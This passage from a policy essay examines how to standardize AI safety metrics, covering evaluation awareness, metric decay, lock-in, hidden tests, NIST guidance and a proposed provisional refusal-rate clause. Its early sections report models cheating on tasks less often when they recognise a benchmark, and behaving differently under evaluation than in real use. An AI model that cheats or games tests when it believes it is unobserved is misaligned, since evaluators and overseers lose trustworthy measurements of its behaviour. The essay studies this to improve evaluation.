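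$$\text{real misbehaviour} - \text{measured misbehaviour} = (s-u)(c-b)$$

AISI's finding gives a value for $s$ alone. If either $s = u$ or $b = c$, the gap is zero.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If a model with Fable 5.2's two rates suspected a test in 96% of test runs and only 10% of real tasks (an invented figure), an evaluator would measure about 8% cheating when the real rate was 31%.

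Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations with how they handled similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's real purpose improved its results substantially, and telling it a false purpose made them substantially worse.

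The two experiments may be compatible. The sentence peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it may have revealed the test's purpose as well as its existence. If so, part of a model's safety score depends on how well it infers what the evaluator wants. Messick would call that construct-irrelevant variance, whether it raises or lowers the score.

Evaluators could report much more about how test awareness affects a model's score. Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company offers little or no estimate of whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. Readers need both the direction and the size of the change to correct the score. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming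 matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that test awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, so the correction isn't always zero.

### Why replacing each metric may not be enough

When a benchmark stops being useful, the usual response is to build a harder one. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary, but they think it treats each failure as a separate technical fault. In their view, metrics keep failing because tests, developers and models belong to one system, in which better scores bring commercial rewards and developers can use the lessons of an evaluation directly in training the next model. The harder benchmark will therefore fail for the same reasons.

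Gasser and colleagues would like oversight bodies to study how each metric fails. If a jailbreak test stops working within six months, for example, a regulator learns roughly how fast developers adapt to its tests, and should also ask whether they adapted by making their models safer. Gasser and colleagues use the management theorist Chris Argyris's term "double loop learning" for questioning the assumptions that made a metric look adequate.

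They propose rules that specify who decides what counts as evidence of harm, and how, rather than setting a target number. Regulators would use several metrics and keep them separate, because a combined score hides trade-offs. For a hiring tool, one metric might cover accuracy, another selection rates across groups, and a third whether the tool performs as well with different applicants. A standing body would check whether each metric still tracked what people wanted to know, and the metric would lapse under a sunset clause unless someone revalidated it.

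The sunset clause is probably the most useful of these ideas because it would require supporters of an established metric to show that it still works, rather than leaving it to someone else to show that it has stopped working, as is usually the case now.

The rest is harder to put into practice. Gasser and colleagues suggest watching for tests that suddenly become too easy and for scores that bunch together at the top, but both would also happen if every developer had fixed the problem. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence from real use, which is scarce for rare harms. Rules about procedure also share a weakness with the European standards that let providers choose their own metrics, since a company may follow the procedure and still choose poor metrics. Gasser and colleagues also claim that every metric decays under enough pressure, which goes further than their examples support.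 Benchmark contamination is common, but that doesn't mean it is inevitable for every kind of test.

### Lock-in

A metric can be hard to replace even when a regulator knows it has stopped working. For example, a group of hospitals might write "at least 95% on the refusal test" into five-year contracts with its chatbot suppliers. If a better test appeared in the second year, the hospitals would have to renegotiate every contract to require it, and a supplier that passed the old test but might fail the new one would have a strong reason to refuse.

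A test is also more expensive to replace once it is mandatory, because assessors have bought software and trained staff for it, and developers run it automatically before each release. If 200 certified companies each had to spend €50,000 on retesting, the switch would cost €10 million. Changing the test before it became mandatory might have taken the committee a few extra meetings.

Replacing a test also means that new scores can't be compared with past ones. A regulator with eight years of refusal rates can show whether chatbots have improved, but the first result from a new test has no earlier results to compare it with. MLCommons would face a small version of this problem if it changed AILuminate's reference system.

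Lock-in is a particular problem in AI because metrics change much faster than the rules that require them. Chinese models' recognition of tests rose within months, while CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for their first standards under the AI Act. A sunset clause would force a decision, but if a replacement weren't ready in time, the regulator would have to either extend a metric it no longer trusted or have no required test.

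### Hidden tests, rotation and outside testers

A standards body can slow a metric's loss of validity by publishing its method but keeping the test questions secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, and by replacing some questions regularly. This should limit memorisation and accidental leaks, though there is little direct evidence on how much longer a hidden or rotated test stays valid than a public one.

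The best indirect evidence is the separate audit in *Teaching Claude Why*, which showed that the improvement on the test hadn't carried over. But the audit was a different kind of test from the original. Keeping the original test's questions secret wouldn't have been enough, because Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on newly generated dilemmas with a similar structure, which could have raised the score even if nobody had seen the questions. Rotating the questions but keeping the same format would probably leave the same problem.

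Aiming at a good enough test can also make a system safer. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and turned the failures into new evaluations. It reports that improving on these led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use, which is the relationship a regulator would want between a score and real use. However, OpenAI changed the model's training and monitoring at the same time, so it's hard to know how much the evaluations contributed.

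Independent testers can try to make tests harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool to do this by simulating realistic deployments. If a model can't distinguish the simulation from ordinary work, $s$ and $u$ in the formula above become equal and the gap disappears, even if the model would have behaved differently in an obvious test.

Independent evaluators may also need access to a model's internal workings. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that they do, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but the argument is sound. An assessor who can only send prompts and read replies can't tell whether a model that passed would have behaved the same way if it hadn't recognised the test.

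## Arguments for standardizing early, and ways to limit the harm

Despite these problems, some researchers want to adopt common metrics first and validate them later. Validation could take years, and if regulators waited for it, companies would go on publishing whatever numbers suited them in the meantime.

### The case for not waiting

Validation is much easier with a common metric. To find out whether refusal rates predict misuse, researchers have to compare scores with outcomes across many chatbots. If 40 hospitals each test a chatbot with their own requests and judge, nobody can pool the results, whereas the same work with a shared test would produce a useful data set.

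Tempest-Walters (2026) builds a research programme on this argument in *Toward AI epidemiology*. An AI judge would score the advice that AI systems give to professionals such as doctors and lenders, checking whether it follows the relevant policy and whether evidence supports it. Institutions would first standardize the scores and make sure they were repeatable, then use them to see where AI advice tends to go wrong. Researchers would wait until the third stage to compare the scores with what later happened to the patients or borrowers. The precedent is cholesterol testing, which was too inaccurate for comparing populations until the CDC, the US public health agency, gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method.

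A shared test also gets more scrutiny. Because τ-bench was public, outsiders could discover that a silent agent passes 38% of its airline tasks. Researchers at Princeton later found that grading errors in the same benchmark made agents look overconfident. Nearly all the agents predicted their own failures better once the faulty tasks were removed, according to the university's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Forty private tests would probably not have received this much scrutiny.

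Regulators also need something they can enforce. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, point out that a law may require a fairness assessment without specifying the method, which leads to inconsistent evaluations. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women who apply for a job are qualified. A hiring tool advances 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones, regardless of sex. It gets a perfect score on equalized odds, because it treats equally qualified men and women alike. But it advances 50 men and 35 women, so its impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) is 0.70. If the law doesn't specify which metric to use, the company can report the one it prefers.

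Car safety standards, for example, did a lot of good while people were still working out what to measure. Weidinger and colleagues describe how the idea of a "crashworthy" car changed over time, and in Europe came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. They cite a US government report that estimated 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012.

Common metrics should also make audits cheaper. In 2022, running Stanford's HELM benchmarks once on 30 models took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of chip time for the open ones. If five countries each required a slightly different version, developers would pay for much of the same work five times. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think such duplication hurts small companies most. They propose that every AI system carry a machine-readable label with a minimum set of common measurements, covering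 bias, energy use and the origins of its data.

### What thermometers can teach

Scientists might never have developed a complete theory of heat if they had refused to use thermometers until they had one. Weidinger and colleagues cite Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, on how early thermometers gave different readings. People learned from these disagreements that they needed a liquid that behaved reliably. Scientists then used better thermometers to understand temperature better, and they could use that understanding to improve the thermometers again.

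But scientists could only discover that one liquid was unreliable because other people were using different ones. If you mark an alcohol thermometer and a mercury thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, they will give different readings between those points, because the liquids expand differently. If an early law had required alcohol, official thermometers would have matched one another, and their shared error might have lasted much longer.

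This history gives more support to common reference points than to a single required test. Evaluators could all test chatbots with one shared set of requests and publish the results, while rival teams test the same chatbots in other ways.

### Why a pass mark should come later

Publishing comparable numbers, without setting a pass mark, satisfies all of these arguments except the one about enforcement. A regulator who wants something to enforce can start with the duty to report those numbers.

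A pass mark can also make a metric harder to validate by narrowing the range of scores available to study, a problem psychologists call range restriction. Suppose refusal rates have a correlation of 0.60 with how well chatbots resist skilled testers. Researchers would need about 20 chatbots to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If a pass mark then keeps low scorers off the market, leaving scores only half as spread out, and the relationship is linear, the correlation among the remaining chatbots will be about 0.35. Researchers will then need about 60 chatbots for the same chance of detecting it.

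Tempest-Walters's own trial shows why repeatable scores aren't enough to justify a threshold. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients, and an AI judge scored all 57 plans twice. The judge's scores for evidential support had a repeatability of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, which meets the first-stage target of 0.75. But GPT-4 had the highest average score, 2.11 out of 3, while the specialists tied with GPT-3.5 at 1.95, so a hospital that required an average of 2.0 would have accepted GPT-4 but not the specialists.

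Tempest-Walters attributes this to the specialists' terse explanations and their use of evidence that was not in the guideline the judge relied on. Even the ranking depends on the choice of summary statistic, since the specialists had the largest share of plans rated high (42%, compared with 37% for each model).

The cholesterol precedent is also weaker than Tempest-Walters suggests. The Framingham Heart Study linked cholesterol to heart disease in 1961 after six years of follow-up, so it was measuring cholesterol by 1955, before the CDC's standardization programme began in the late 1950s. Tempest-Walters writes that the study could reliably find this link only after standardization, but a single team that measured consistently could apparently find it by itself. Other laboratories needed a common method to apply the finding to their own patients. Likewise, one well-funded team could start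 validating a refusal test without waiting for a standard.

The argument for standardizing first also depends on somebody paying for the later study. Tempest-Walters sets no date for the third stage. Institutions would have records they could use for compliance from the first day, which would leave them little reason to fund research that might show the scores were worthless. None of Agarwal and Nene's five layers (laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification) is devoted to checking whether the metrics predict harm. Car regulators had an easier job because governments count road deaths every year anyway.

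### Standardizing the process of measurement

A standards body could instead specify how evaluators develop a metric and leave the choice of metric to them. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend borrowing such a process from the social sciences. It has four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments for measuring it, and the measurements.

Their main example is a test of how often a chatbot demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups and defines demeaning text by patterns such as comparing people to animals or to a disease. The evaluator then writes instructions for human raters or builds a classifier to count those patterns. Because the definition comes first and is written in ordinary language, people who couldn't assess the classifier can still object to the definition. For example, a disabled person might notice that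 it misses text that calls disabled people "inspirational".

The same process would improve a refusal test, because whoever writes the definition would have to specify how to count partial refusals. That decision may currently be hidden in a judge's prompt.

Wallach and colleagues also want evaluators to re-examine validity whenever they use a metric in a new context, and to require stronger evidence for high-stakes uses. They admit there is no definitive answer to how much evidence is enough, so this approach has the same weakness as the European standards that leave the choice of metric to the provider. Two companies could follow the process correctly and still produce numbers that nobody can compare, which would undermine the main reason for standardizing early. The process seems more useful as a condition for admitting a metric to a standard, because one committee could then do the work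 once for everyone.

### Comparing the designs

There are at least five other ways to limit the harm from an unproven metric, and a regulator can combine them:

| Design | What it requires | Who pays | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardize the process | Written definitions, methods and validity checks | Whoever develops the metric | Good paperwork can accompany a bad metric |
| Report without a threshold | The same measurements and raw counts from everyone | Developers | Readers invent pass marks, or companies hide bad results |
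| Let a poor score trigger validation | Low scorers must investigate and justify or fix the result | Low-scoring developers | A bad system with a good score escapes |
| Give provisional status | Evidence by a deadline, or the metric expires | The standards body, perhaps through a fee | The body extends the deadline or accepts a weak study |
| Follow up real outcomes | Records that link scores to later harm | Developers, users and regulators | Harms are rare, or nobody reports them |
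| Print the permitted claim | A certificate that states what the score supports | The certifier, at very little cost | Buyers ignore the wording |

Wasi and colleagues propose something close to reporting without a threshold. Their label would include at least two fairness metrics and their definitions, and each country would apply its own thresholds. A digital signature could prove that nobody had altered the numbers afterwards. They recognise that it couldn't prove the developer had run an honest test, so they want independent auditors to rerun evaluations on the same data. Developers would also have to explain their choice of metrics, which should make flattering choices easier to notice. Energy use is probably the easiest item to standardize early, because engineers can measure it directly once they agree on the hardware and the task.

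The federal Uniform Guidelines on hiring tests used a threshold to trigger further investigation. This approach suits a safety metric of doubtful validity because a low score can be stronger evidence of a problem than a high score is of safety. But developers will learn to score just above the threshold, and a chatbot that refuses every request will never fall below it. Regulators should therefore also investigate a few randomly chosen high-scoring systems in the same way.

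A provisional metric should expire automatically if its validation study is late. Drug companies often kept their accelerated approvals while the confirmatory trial was unfinished, so they could benefit from delay. Automatic expiry would give a metric's supporters a reason to finish the study on time.

Tracking outcomes after release can reveal problems that no earlier test would have caught. Weidinger and colleagues cite the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, which helped researchers link a COVID-19 vaccine to heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment describes a growing need for this work.

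Researchers should also check a score against what happened to the patient or borrower, rather than against whether professionals disagreed with the AI. Tempest-Walters notes that professionals who see a low score on an AI's advice may overrule the advice for that reason. Their disagreement is then poor evidence that the score was right.

Printing the permitted claim is worth doing in every case because it takes so little effort. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that evaluators begin by stating exactly what they want to claim, and a standard could require certifiers to do the same.

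### What NIST's guidance asks for

NIST's 2026 documents mostly help evaluators think about validity and don't endorse particular safety metrics. According to Princeton University's summary, NIST's January draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, includes steps for evaluators to define their objectives, choose benchmarks that fit them, analyse uncertainty and qualify their claims. These practices would prevent many exaggerated claims.

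*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science [NAAIMES], 2026), which builds on the NIST draft, gives the most explicit advice on construct validity. It recommends that evaluators define the construct and explain how their tasks relate to it. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts an outcome. If a program does the scoring, they should compare its scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

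The document also warns that evaluators who automate may drift towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. This is a particular danger for early standards, because a committee in a hurry will probably prefer a test that already runs automatically, even if a slower one measures the property better.

Two other NIST projects address narrower problems. NIST's *New Report* describes AI 800-3, which is meant to improve the statistical validity of benchmark results. NIST tested its statistical method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, estimating how accurate the models would be beyond the sampled questions and how difficult each question was. A better estimate of accuracy doesn't establish that the questions measure the right thing. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July, that supplies common metrics and scoring and hides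 the test data from developers. Hiding the data should reduce contamination, but the questions could still fail to measure the right thing.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) describes a four-stage method for each organisation to design an assessment around its own goals, rather than adopt a common metric. This suits a hospital with particular patients, but two hospitals may get results they can't compare. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions in AI measurement, and notes that claims about what AI can do often don't match what the benchmark measured. A standards body can therefore use NIST's questions about validity, but it will have to find evidence that its own metric is valid.

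### A clause for a provisional refusal rate

A standards body that wanted to use refusal rates now could write a clause like this:

A standard can limit the harm from an unproven metric by restricting its use and setting a deadline for evidence. For example, a standard for chatbot refusal rates could let regulators use the rate to decide which chatbots to examine more closely, but forbid anyone from citing it under the standard as proof that a chatbot is safe. From 1 July 2027, developers would have to publish how many harmful and harmless requests each chatbot received and refused, and each report would have to state, "Provisional metric. Nobody has yet shown that it predicts misuse." If a chatbot refused fewer than 90% of the harmful requests, its developer would have to have independent testers investigate and publish their findings. By 1 July 2028, the standards body would have to publish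 an independent study of 20 chatbots that score below 90% and 20 that score at least 95%, funded by developers through an equal fee for each chatbot they report. Skilled testers who don't know the scores would spend 24 hours on each chatbot, seeking help with harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If they succeeded against at least six more low scorers than high scorers, the metric would keep its status for two years and then need a new study. If they didn't, or if the study was late, the rules on using the rate and investigating low scorers would expire on 1 January 2029, but developers would still have to publish the counts.

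The requirement of six is strict enough to catch most useless metrics. If the testers could misuse half the chatbots in each group, the metric would survive only about 4% of the time. If they could misuse 80% of the low scorers and 30% of the high scorers, it would survive about 95% of the time. If those rates were 70% and 40%, it would survive only 57% of the time, so a modestly useful metric might well expire. That seems acceptable, because developers would still publish the counts and researchers could try again. These figures assume that the chatbots are independent, so the study shouldn't include 20 versions of the same model.

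The study would need 960 hours of testing. At an assumed €150 an hour, that would cost €144,000, or €720 for each of 200 chatbots. Expert supervision and access could easily double this, but €1,440 per chatbot would still be small compared with the €50,000 each company would pay to replace an established test in the earlier example.

Because the clause has no pass mark, low-scoring chatbots could stay on the market, subject to other laws, and the researchers could study them. If they couldn't find 20, the standards body would have to compare the highest and lowest scorers available and would be less likely to detect a difference. The study also couldn't show how often a chatbot would contribute to a rare catastrophe. But developers would have had up to a year to aim at the metric by then, so the study would detect some of the gaming that an earlier one would miss.
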